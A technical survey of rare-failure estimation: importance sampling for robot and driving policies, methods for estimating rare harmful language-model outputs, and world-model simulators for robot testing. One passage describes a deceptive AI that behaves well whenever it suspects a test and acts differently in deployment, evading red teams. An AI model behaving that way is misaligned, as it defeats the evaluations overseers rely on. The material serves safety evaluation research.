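where N is the number of runs in the mixture, Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and W = 1/(1 − α) is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the test hasn't drawn, which is exactly what the ordinary interval leaves out. If the Gaussian process misses some failures, the limit becomes looser but remains valid.

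For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain testing, with β set to one in a million. The guarantee was useful in practice because the learned region had missed some of the failures. In a second test, with cars in adaptive cruise control, the failure probability was 0.00845. Neither system is a learned policy, and the quadrotor uses a classical feedback controller. Both also fail often enough for plain testing to measure their failure probabilities easily, since a million quadrotor runs contain about 13,700 failures.

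The last term is a serious problem for rarer failures. If no easy start fails in the half-and-half test of the driving agent, with 100,000 runs and β = 5%, the estimate is 0.00009, the second term is 0.00001 and the last is 0.00017, which gives a limit of 0.00027. This limit is valid, but a plain test of the same size with the expected ten failures gives a lower one, 0.00017. By our calculation, the mixture would give the lower of the two limits only if each test had more than 15 million runs.

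A sharper inequality could reduce the last term but not remove it. Suppose a policy fails only in a region with deployment probability ε, and the guided proposal never samples that region. Then only the ordinary runs can produce a failure, so the tester needs at least 3/((1 − α)ε) runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with 3/ε for plain testing. A guarantee that holds wherever the failures are must cover this case, so it requires more runs than the rule of three when no failures are seen.

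To certify a very safe learned policy in fewer runs, the tester has to assume something about where the policy can fail, for instance that it has no important failures outside the regions where weaker versions failed. This assumption is plausible within a single training run, but the guided test can't confirm it. The certification method also requires the tester to know how likely every starting condition is in deployment. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research, adds that any such limit on risk depends on a realistic enough simulator and an appropriate operating distribution.

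## How are rare outputs of language models estimated?

Importance sampling can only count failures that the test produces, so if a guided test of a language model never triggers a failure, the estimate is zero. In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, argued that this method won't be good enough for advanced AI systems, because some catastrophic failures may be so rare that no search finds an input that causes them. Testers would then need estimators that work without such an input.

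### Estimating a failure that no search can find

The argument is strongest for a deceptive system, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test but plans to act differently in deployment. To catch it, a red team would have to invent an input that the system mistakes for a real opportunity to cause harm. The system may make that mistake too rarely for any red team to see it. But a harmless system would act catastrophically far less often, because a catastrophe takes a complicated series of actions that is very unlikely to happen by accident. Even a crude estimate could therefore distinguish the two systems, as long as the method can measure very small probabilities.

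The Center proposed calculating the probability from the network's internal structure. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if an action scores too high on 20 measures at once, and each measure depends on an internal feature that is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Ordinary runs are enough to measure how often each feature is active, so nobody has to find an input that activates all 20.

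Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a case where this kind of reasoning clearly beats search. In their example, a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the bits as random coin flips gives that output a probability of about 2^−256.

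The method's weakness is that it assumes the features are independent. If the 20 features in the first example always occur together, the chance of an alarm is 1/100, which is 10^38 times higher than the estimate. The Center described a similar problem with its simplest method, which approximates the distribution of activations in one layer and uses it to predict the distribution in the next. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value in its first layer, computes the same value in its second, and reports whether the two agree. They always agree, but a method that can't detect the repeated computation treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

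Critics compared the proposal with certified robustness, a field that tracks ranges of possible activations through a network to prove that it makes no errors on a given set of inputs. These ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. The Center replied that it wanted a best guess, which doesn't have to cover the worst case and so needn't widen in the same way. It conceded that this makes it hard to know whether the guess is reasonable, especially if developers train the system to lower that guess. Critics also doubted that anyone could track enough correlations inside a large network without using more computation than training did. The Center hoped to track only the correlations that training had selected for, but one of its researchers agreed that the plan was not very likely to work.

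### Importance sampling against fitted logits

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Center, compared the two approaches on transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. They counted an input as a "failure" if a particular token had the highest logit. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which every token was drawn independently.

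To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each network on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would rarely have produced the chosen token.

They tried two forms of importance sampling. The first samples an input token more often if it tends to raise the target token's logit, and treats each position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together raise the logit.

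The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The second splits the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part of any run with the second part of any other, turning 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

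Wu and Hilton report mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into typical multiplicative errors, so a figure of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
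| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better on the largest network, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But these results overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone testing for a real rare failure wouldn't have those true probabilities.

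Recombining activations works best when both parts contribute equally to the failure. For a failure with probability p, it then needs about 1/√p runs, or about 32,000 if p is one in a billion. If one part alone decides the outcome, recombining saves no runs. When Wu and Hilton gave this method many more runs, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, still below that of importance sampling. The remaining error was bias from assuming that the two parts are independent.

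This result doesn't refute the Center's argument, because the test included only failures that occurred at least a few times in 4.3 billion random inputs. The argument concerns failures that no search can find, which would have had no reference value. Another reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in the fitted methods is that an estimate that doesn't depend on failing inputs could give developers a new way to make failures rarer. Training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate mostly means training it on the failing inputs that the search found, which developers already do.

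### Sampling from an altered copy

A language model can also fail on an ordinary prompt through an unlucky choice of output tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open-weight models with safety training on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

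To estimate the probability for each request with fewer samples, the researchers draw answers from an altered copy of the target model. The copy has the same weights, but they shift its internal activations to make harmful answers more common. An automated judge classifies each answer as harmful or not. The importance weights are easy to compute because both models calculate the probability of every token they might produce.

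The researchers can keep the copy close to the target by blending the two models' token probabilities at every step, and by switching to the target itself after the opening tokens. Switching protects much better against extreme weights. If they blend at every step without switching, the upper limit on the weight grows exponentially with the output's length, as it does in simulated runs. With an equal blend and a switch after the tenth token, the weight can't exceed 2^10, or about 1,000.

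The first experiment used a tenth of the requests to choose one setting for each target, then applied that setting to all the requests. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. In a second experiment, on flattery and made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

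These results are convincing for probabilities well above 0.0001, but the reference values become unreliable near that level. They come from 10,000 plain samples, so a reference value of 0.0001 is based on one harmful answer. The 95% interval around it runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a factor of about 220. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer as five in a trillion. That could be correct, or the copy could have missed the kind of harmful answer Phi-4 is most likely to give.

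Rewording the requests also greatly changed the risk. The researchers had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the average risk would be at least 0.7%, thousands of times higher than for the original. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be far from the risk in deployment. The researchers also used estimates for some of the wordings to forecast the worst risk among the others, a form of tail extrapolation.

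### Training the copy to fail more often

Yang and colleagues point out that this method needs examples of the failure in order to build and tune the altered copy. For a one-in-a-billion failure, collecting those examples is as hard as the original problem. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, trains the copy's weights without them.

The training uses a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. At each step, the copy generates outputs, and the training adjusts the copy's parameters to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the target's token probabilities. The penalty grows when a few outputs dominate the importance weights and shrinks when the weights are fairly even. After training, Yang and colleagues keep the copy fixed and draw fresh outputs from it for an ordinary weighted estimate.

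The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that favours any delete command would produce many harmless attempts, which waste samples but don't distort the estimate. Favouring only one way of deleting data would be worse, because the copy might rarely delete data in other ways.

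The variance formula separates these two problems. If a share r of the copy's outputs are failures, the squared relative error of an estimate from N outputs is

(1 − r + D) / (rN),

where D measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if the copy has made every failure commoner by the same factor. When r is one half and D is zero, 100 outputs give a relative standard error of 10%. When D is 100, the same accuracy takes about 20,000 outputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training can't measure D reliably, since it has the same blind spot as other checks based on observed weights.

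### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

In the main test, an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens counted as a failure if it contained a particular token. Yang and colleagues could measure the probability of this artificial failure independently. At each position, the target model computes the probability of that token even when it picks another. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary outputs, and stopping if the token appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. The reference values calculated this way had relative standard errors of about 1% even for the rarest events. The trained copy didn't use this shortcut, which wouldn't exist for a failure such as deleting a database.

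They judge accuracy by the *quantile log error*, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

over many repeated estimates. An error of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. They prefer this measure to the mean squared error because a few huge overestimates can dominate the mean. If none of them happens to occur in the repeats, a poor estimator looks good.

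However, the measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates. The driving test that sent 99% of its runs to hard starts would have a quantile log error below 0.1, even though one campaign in a hundred overestimates the risk by a factor of 11. This may be acceptable for a safety decision, since the ignored estimates in that test are too high, but the measure can't show whether an estimator is unbiased.

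Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million parameters. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained copy needed about 1,100 outputs on average to reach an error of 1 on this measure, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even including training, the copy reduced the amount of computation by a factor of about 950. For all three output lengths, the average saving in this probability range was more than 800-fold at every accuracy level they plotted. With only 128 outputs per estimate, the average error for 60 events rarer than one in 10 million was 1.17, or a factor of about 15.

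Savings were much smaller for failures that required three particular tokens:

| Three tokens must appear | Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, trained copy | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.017 times |
| In order | 0.0000013 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| In any order | 0.000081 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 times | 0.56 times |
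| In any order | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

A saving below 1 in the last column means that the trained copy used more computing than plain sampling. In every row, training and sampling together used about as much computing as 70,000 plain outputs, most of it for training. The method therefore saves computing only for events rarer than about one in 23,000, and beyond that point the saving grows almost in proportion to rarity.

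The savings were 50 times smaller for three tokens than for one mostly because the single-token events were rarer, and plain sampling needs more outputs to estimate rarer events. The number of outputs that the copy needed is a better measure of difficulty. For 10-token outputs, it was about 350 on average for single-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, 1,152 for the rarest ordered sequence, and 4,096 for the rarest set in any order. The set is harder because the copy has to cover every possible order of its tokens.

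For the same reason, the 800-fold saving isn't directly comparable with the 10-to-20-fold saving from shifting activations. The two methods were tested at very different probabilities, and Yang and colleagues didn't try shifting activations on their events. The smaller saving also counts only the answers sampled after the altered copy was chosen. But one altered copy served hundreds of requests, while Yang and colleagues trained a new copy for each event. For probabilities around 0.0001, shifting activations may well take less computation.

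### Finding rare outputs without training a copy

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics that edits outputs instead of altering the target. The method starts with an ordinary completion of the prompt, cuts it off at some point and generates a new ending. It then uses a rule based on a score to keep either the old completion or the new one. Repeating this many times gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each completion depends only on the one before.

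In the long run, the chain visits each completion with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(−λφ), where φ is the score and λ sets the strength of the tilt. If λ is −1 and one completion scores five points higher than another, the tilt raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 148. Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of λ, so that some explore ordinary completions and others extreme ones, and combine them into a single estimate. Combining them requires solving for the unknown constants that make each tilted distribution add up to 1. They demonstrated the method by estimating how often an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

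As with splitting, short chains can give a biased estimate, because a chain that makes small edits may never move from one kind of failure to another, or may never reach a failure. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their single-token events, using 38% more computing than their own method needed for training and generating 128 outputs. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

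That comparison is useful, but it comes from the developers of a competing method. It also covers events chosen because they are easy to verify, while Dorman and colleagues designed their demonstration around graded scores such as readability. Dorman and colleagues describe plain sampling as the only directly comparable method for their problem, which is hard to accept now that altered copies can be used on the same kind of problem. We still need a comparison by a third group, on failures that none of the developers chose.

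Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also avoid training a copy. Their method generates many outputs in parallel and pauses at several checkpoints to group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then duplicates those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones.

For example, suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and four of them look dangerous. The method might continue with 50 copies drawn from those four and 50 of the other 96. The 50 copies share the dangerous group's total weight of 0.04, so each gets 0.0008. The other 50 share the remaining 0.96, so each gets 0.0192. Every new token comes from the unaltered target. The estimate of p is the total weight of the outputs that failed.

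Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the method sorts the outputs, so a poor sorting rule only increases the variance. They sort the outputs using the target's internal activations, which can contain early signs of whether an answer will be unsafe. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, with both small and large targets. Testers can also reuse the same outputs if they later change the definition of failure, whereas a copy trained for one definition may cover failures under another poorly.

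Weighted ensembles depend on early warning signs, so they are better suited to failures that develop gradually, such as a story that becomes steadily more toxic. If a failure comes from a single one-in-a-million token and nothing beforehand makes that token more likely, duplicating partial outputs won't help, because the target model still has to generate it by chance. An altered copy of the model can raise the token's probability directly.

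### Larger targets and imperfect judges

Most of the strongest evidence comes from small target models. The largest that Yang and colleagues tested has about 2.6 billion parameters. Its trained copies needed about four times as many outputs as those of GPT-2 Small for single-token events of similar rarity, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary may be one reason. They kept the targets small because checking hundreds of estimates takes many outputs, so we don't yet know how the savings change with model size.

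For real failures, errors by the judge may be a bigger problem than the sampling. In the experiments with harmful requests, the judge was a small language model. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Some of the 74% of requests that eventually drew a "harmful" answer from Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be false alarms. The lower share for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than one in 10,000, since a constant rate above about one in 50,000 would have flagged more requests. But even a rate of one in 50,000 would be 20 times a true failure probability of one in a million.

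Missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do. A judge that misses half the harmful answers makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, while a small rate of false alarms can make it too high by a factor of hundreds. Sampling from an altered copy of the model can also hide false alarms. If the judge sometimes flags ordinary refusals and the copy rarely refuses, a typical test of the copy will contain none of these false alarms. The resulting estimate may then, only by luck, be closer to the true risk than one from plain sampling.

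### Access and long agent runs

An outside tester can't apply most of these methods to a commercial language model, because training a copy of the model or shifting its activations requires its weights, and reweighting requires the probability of every sampled token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* suggests that future methods might need only the token probabilities and the ability to choose how an answer begins. The Markov chain and the weighted ensemble could probably work without the token probabilities, which can cancel out of the calculation. The tester may only need to make the model continue a partial output and to score the text from outside. These scores would give weaker guidance than internal activations do, and nobody has yet shown how well this works on a commercial system.

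Long outputs are difficult, like long simulated runs, because errors in the importance weights multiply. If each token's weight varies independently by 10%, and every output is a failure, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 65 outputs of 50 tokens but 2.1 million outputs of 1,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues saw no such loss of efficiency at three lengths from 10 to 50 tokens. For their rarest events, the saving in outputs stayed above a million-fold at each length. But 50 tokens is only a few sentences, and an agent may generate many thousands in one task. If the target reasons before it answers, the weight has to include the reasoning too.

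An agent's behavior also depends on users and tools. The probabilities of a database's replies cancel out of the weight, as the physics of a simulated aircraft does. But a copy altered to delete data more often can't safely run on a real database, so the test needs a simulated one. Conversations with several turns also need a simulated user. The reweighting corrects only for the altered copy, not for differences between the simulated user or database and the real one.

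## What happens when a learned simulator replaces the real runs?

Robotics teams often simulate everything outside the policy, not just a user or a database. They fit a world model to recorded runs, let the policy act inside it, and report the share of simulated runs that fail as a plug-in estimate. We write p_sim for the value this estimate approaches as the number of simulated runs grows, so its bias is p_sim − p.

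### How small errors add up

Suppose a run has T steps. At each step, the real world produces the next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the policy's action. The simulator uses its own probabilities. We can measure its error at one step by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. Suppose this error is at most ε at every step.

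Now imagine a mixed run in which the simulator produces the first k steps and the real world produces the rest. Let p_k be its probability of failure. A run with k = 0 is entirely real, so p_0 = p, and a run with k = T is entirely simulated, so p_T = p_sim. Going from p_(k−1) to p_k changes only the source of step k, which can change the probability of failure by at most ε. After T such changes,

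|p_sim − p| ≤ T × ε.

For p = 0.0001 and 100 steps, this guarantees an error below half of p only if ε is below 0.0000005, which means that the simulator's probability for every possible event at every step must be within one in two million of the correct value.

Suppose, for example, that a tyre bursts with a probability of 0.0000005 per step and always causes a crash, and that the simulator is perfect except that its tyres never burst. Over a 100-step run, the probability of a burst is about 0.00005, and the simulator misses all of these crashes, which make up half of the failures. To have a 95% chance of recording even one burst, the team would need 60,000 real runs, or six million steps. That is twice the 30,000 clean runs that would show directly that p is below 0.0001.

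### Which errors matter?

The bound is usually very pessimistic, because it treats every error as if it led to a failure. Let V(s) again be the probability that a real run now in state s will end in failure. The change from p_(k−1) to p_k is exactly

(average V after a simulated step k) − (average V after a real step k),

where both steps start from the states that the simulator has reached so far. An error that replaces one state with another that has the same V makes no difference. A driving simulator might draw every cloud wrongly, so that none of its images ever matches a real one. Its total variation distance is then 1 at each step, and the bound says only that the error in p is at most 100, which is no help for a probability. Yet if the clouds affect neither the policy nor the car, p_sim is exactly right.

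A simulator's errors matter only when they move runs onto or off the paths to failure, and recorded data contain very little about those paths. If the failure probability p is 0.0001, 10,000 recorded runs contain one failure on average. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the recorded steps, and getting this one run completely wrong barely raises that average. Robot datasets also consist largely of successful demonstrations by people or scripts. Li and colleagues, who developed the DreamTrue world model, give this shortage of failures as a reason why world models predict failures badly, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason.

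Errors also grow during a run, because a world model bases each prediction on its earlier ones. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, describe this problem in Ctrl-World, a robot world model that takes six past video frames and generates the next five for each of three cameras. It was trained on real past frames, but in use those frames are soon its own output, with flaws it never learned to handle, and within seconds a bowl can dissolve into a blob. The researchers trained the model further on its own output. It generated up to nine clips in a row, then sixteen alternative continuations, and the training favoured those closest to the recorded video. In a blind comparison, people preferred the retrained model's videos 80% of the time. This experiment measured visual quality, so we don't know whether the training brought simulated failure rates closer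 to the real ones.

### How well do simulated success rates agree with real ones?

Tu and colleagues report that success rates simulated with their world model, HF-WM, agreed very closely with real ones. They compared six general-purpose robot policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world tests, on the same 90 sessions. For each session, HF-WM received the first camera image and the actions the policy had taken, and generated a video of what would happen. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the task had succeeded. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. The simulated ranking matched the real one except that it tied two policies whose real results differed by a single session.

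In a similar test, DreamTrue had an average error of 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World. Four policies carried out three two-armed tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and the test measured how closely each world model reproduced the outcomes from the recorded actions. A conventional physics simulator provided the reference outcomes.

In both tests the world model replayed recorded actions, so the policy never reacted to anything the model generated. This makes the task easier, because the actions can reveal the outcome. If a robot drops a cup and reaches down again, the second reach strongly suggests that the cup fell. Recording the actions also required running the policy in the reference environment. Replaying them is therefore a useful check on a world model, but it doesn't save any of the runs that a plug-in estimate is supposed to replace.

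### From tens of percent to one in ten thousand

A small average error can hide many wrong predictions. The results that Li and colleagues report for individual runs show this:

| World model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Simulated failure rate | Reference failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 59.6% | 60% |
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 54.6% | 60% |

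DreamTrue was wrong about nearly one run in ten, but its two kinds of error almost cancelled. They could cancel only because failures and successes were both common. If we apply the same error rates to a policy with p = 0.0001, the simulated failure rate is

0.0001 × 132/144 + 0.9999 × 11/96 ≈ 0.115,

which is more than 1,100 times too high. A policy that never fails would get almost the same result, 11.46% instead of 11.47%.

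A very safe policy would probably perform the task more cleanly and cause fewer false alarms than these policies did. But for false alarms to add less than half of p to the estimated failure rate, they would have to occur in fewer than one successful run in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 60,000 successful runs with no false alarms. The HF-WM test had 540 runs. Even if the model had reproduced every outcome correctly, the test would only have shown that its error rate was below about 0.6%, a bound 56 times as large as p.

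The correlation is even less informative about rare failures. A simulator that halved every policy's failure rate would still have a correlation of 1. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in a million have success rates only about a hundredth of a percentage point apart. That difference is undetectable on a scale where policies differ by tens of points, and it is far smaller than HF-WM's average error of 2.4 points.

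### Simulators that expect success

False alarms make the plug-in estimate too high, but a world model can also show failing actions as successful, which makes the estimate too low. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu and colleagues looked for this second error by altering successful demonstrations. They weakened the robot's grip, made it release an object too early or tilted its wrist, then executed the altered actions to see whether the task still succeeded. On LIBERO-Goal, one suite of simulated tasks, 484 of the altered demonstrations failed and 1,196 succeeded.

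The released world model scored about 80% of these failures as likely successes. Its average score was 0.601 for the failing actions and 0.603 for matching actions that succeeded, so it barely distinguished the two. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about half the time, as it would by chance. On the other three suites, the model scored 66%, 55% and 2.5% of the failures as likely successes. The 2.5% comes from the suite where it gave nearly everything a low score.

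Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose that whenever a gripper is next to a cup in the training data, it closes correctly and lifts the cup. A model can then ignore the action and still predict that the cup will rise. They prove that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses it. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but the proof doesn't show that the trained network ignores the action. Having some failures in the data wasn't enough to prevent these errors. The 2,000 original training records included 300 failed runs, and a model trained with those repeated more often still scored 78% of the test failures as likely successes.

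If a simulator shows 80% of failures as successes and never shows a success as a failure, its failure rate p_sim is one fifth of the true rate p. But when p is small, even a low rate of false alarms can push p_sim above p. So a team that doesn't know both error rates can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

DreamTrue and HF-WM both try to reduce the optimism without recordings of failures. Li and colleagues altered recorded actions, had DreamTrue generate videos of the results, and used a second model trained on human annotations to penalise visible defects, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%. Tu and colleagues likewise trained HF-WM with rewards for videos that were physically plausible and followed the altered actions. They compared it with six earlier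 models on 100 successful and 100 failed real runs. The earlier models generally reproduced the failed runs less accurately than the successful ones, while HF-WM reproduced both almost equally well. However, the failed runs came from a separate collection, so unfamiliar scenes may explain some of the earlier models' difficulty.

This kind of training can remove impossible events, but it doesn't teach the model how often possible ones happen. A cup slipping from a weak grip and a cup staying in it both look plausible, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them, but the failure probability depends on how often each occurs. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may reward videos that look right but are physically wrong.

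### Training on altered demonstrations

Xu and colleagues used real outcomes instead. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration, changes the actions from some point on by varying amounts, and executes the changed sequence. It then adds the failures and the remaining successes to the original data and trains the released model further. The new data contain similar situations in which different actions led to different outcomes, so a model that ignores the action can no longer fit them well.

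They added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from LIBERO-Goal. The table compares the result with a model that received the same amount of extra training on the original data alone:

| Suite | Failures scored as likely successes | Successes scored as likely failures | Chance that a success outscores a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 50% → 74% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 52% → 63% |
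| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 48% → 49% |

The last column shows that the model learned to tell successes from failures, and some of this carried over to two suites from which it had seen no altered demonstrations. However, the 30% comes from the best of four training runs, and the other three gave high scores to between 38% and 43% of the failures. False alarms on LIBERO-Goal also increased, mainly for tilted wrists, where the share of successes scored as likely failures rose from 35% to 68%. If a team counted low scores as failures, a policy that always succeeded in runs like these would get an estimated failure rate of 38%. Undisturbed successes might cause fewer false alarms, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of several thousand for the model to be useful at p = 0.0001.

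The method also worked on a physical robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. In two evaluations with 15 failing action sequences each, a different world model generated videos of the outcomes. With extra training on successful demonstrations alone, 27 of the 30 videos were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, compared with 10 with CureWM. This measure exaggerates how often the videos wrongly show success. When three people judged videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them, they saw a success in 8 of 15 before the extra training and in none after CureWM. Training on the cup task didn't clearly help when the robot had to pick up a cube instead.

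The policy's ordinary failures were less useful as training data than altered demonstrations that had failed. Xu and colleagues ran a policy 8,000 times to collect 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failed altered demonstrations, keeping the other data and the length of training the same. On average, successes scored 0.014 higher than failures with the first model and 0.124 higher with the second. But the test consisted of altered demonstrations, which gave the second model an advantage. We don't know which model would do better on the failures a deployed policy produces on its own.

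It is also unclear how far CureWM helps with new kinds of failure. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of the added data, the model improved slightly on one set of wrist-tilt failures, where the share scored as likely successes fell from 83% to 75%, but got worse on another, where it rose from 58% to 70%. Leaving out weak grips or early releases did less harm. New kinds of failure matter for tail risk because nobody is likely to have thought of including the rarest failures in the added data. The main test was also fairly close to the training data, since only 53 of its 484 failures came from demonstrations that the original data didn't contain. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models rank policies better.

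### Do policies fail in the same way inside a world model?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, let the policies act inside the world models, so that each generated image affected the next action. In their largest experiment, five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in a physics simulator and in seven world models. They also repeated the physics simulations to see how much the results varied by chance:

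| Measure | Repeated reference runs | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 points | 34 points |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage of a task | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |

The best correlation of success rates is far below HF-WM's 0.983, but replayed actions are only one difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task and averaged the results, while Tu and colleagues combined all the sessions for each policy, which smooths out errors on individual tasks. HF-WM also wasn't among the seven models.

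The second row concerns why the policies fail, and distinguishes planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The third row concerns when they fail. In a task where the robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. Inside the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would work on the wrong part of the policy. The model with the best correlation of success rates did little better on timing, with a stage correlation of 0.052.

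To study when policies fail, Zhang and colleagues searched for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that changed the success rate by at least 30 points. In one case, a policy always succeeded with a bottle turned by 60 degrees and always failed with it turned by 80 degrees. In four of the seven world models, the success rate rose instead, in one it didn't change, and in two it fell by only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs and all seven models, 95% of the comparisons understated the change. This is partly because of how they chose the pairs, since a model can't overstate a change from 100% to 0%. But the typical errors were large, between 46 and 72 points depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 2 points or less for repeated reference runs.

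A world model that smooths out such differences will underestimate rare failures that come from unusual conditions. In our driving example, 1% of starts are hard and fail with probability 0.009. If a simulator got the easy starts right but showed only a fifth of that probability on the hard ones, as the better models did with the bottle, p_sim would be about 0.000028 instead of 0.0001.

Errors by the judge matter here, as they do for language models. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label the videos and an expert settle their disagreements. People who checked a sample of the videos the two AI models agreed on gave the same label 97% of the time. The 3% disagreement is small compared with success rates of tens of percent, but it is 300 times a failure probability of 0.0001.

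### What are world models useful for?

World models save a great deal of work. Testing a physical robot ties up the machine and takes people to supervise it and reset the scene. With a conventional simulator, somebody has to build each scene. A world model has to be trained on recordings, but can then run day and night on ordinary computing hardware. A team can also use it to test crashes and dropped glasses without hurting anyone or breaking anything, which matters most for failures too dangerous to provoke on purpose.

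Plug-in estimates can be good enough for comparing policies that fail often, even when the individual rates are wrong. If a simulator misses half of every policy's failures, the ranking is still correct. HF-WM and DreamTrue ranked policies well in their replay tests. The ranking goes wrong when the bias differs between policies, and the negative correlation in the *WorldFailBench* results shows that a world model can systematically rank worse policies above better ones. A few hundred real runs are enough to check a ranking when success rates differ by tens of percentage points, but not when every policy fails less than once in a thousand runs.

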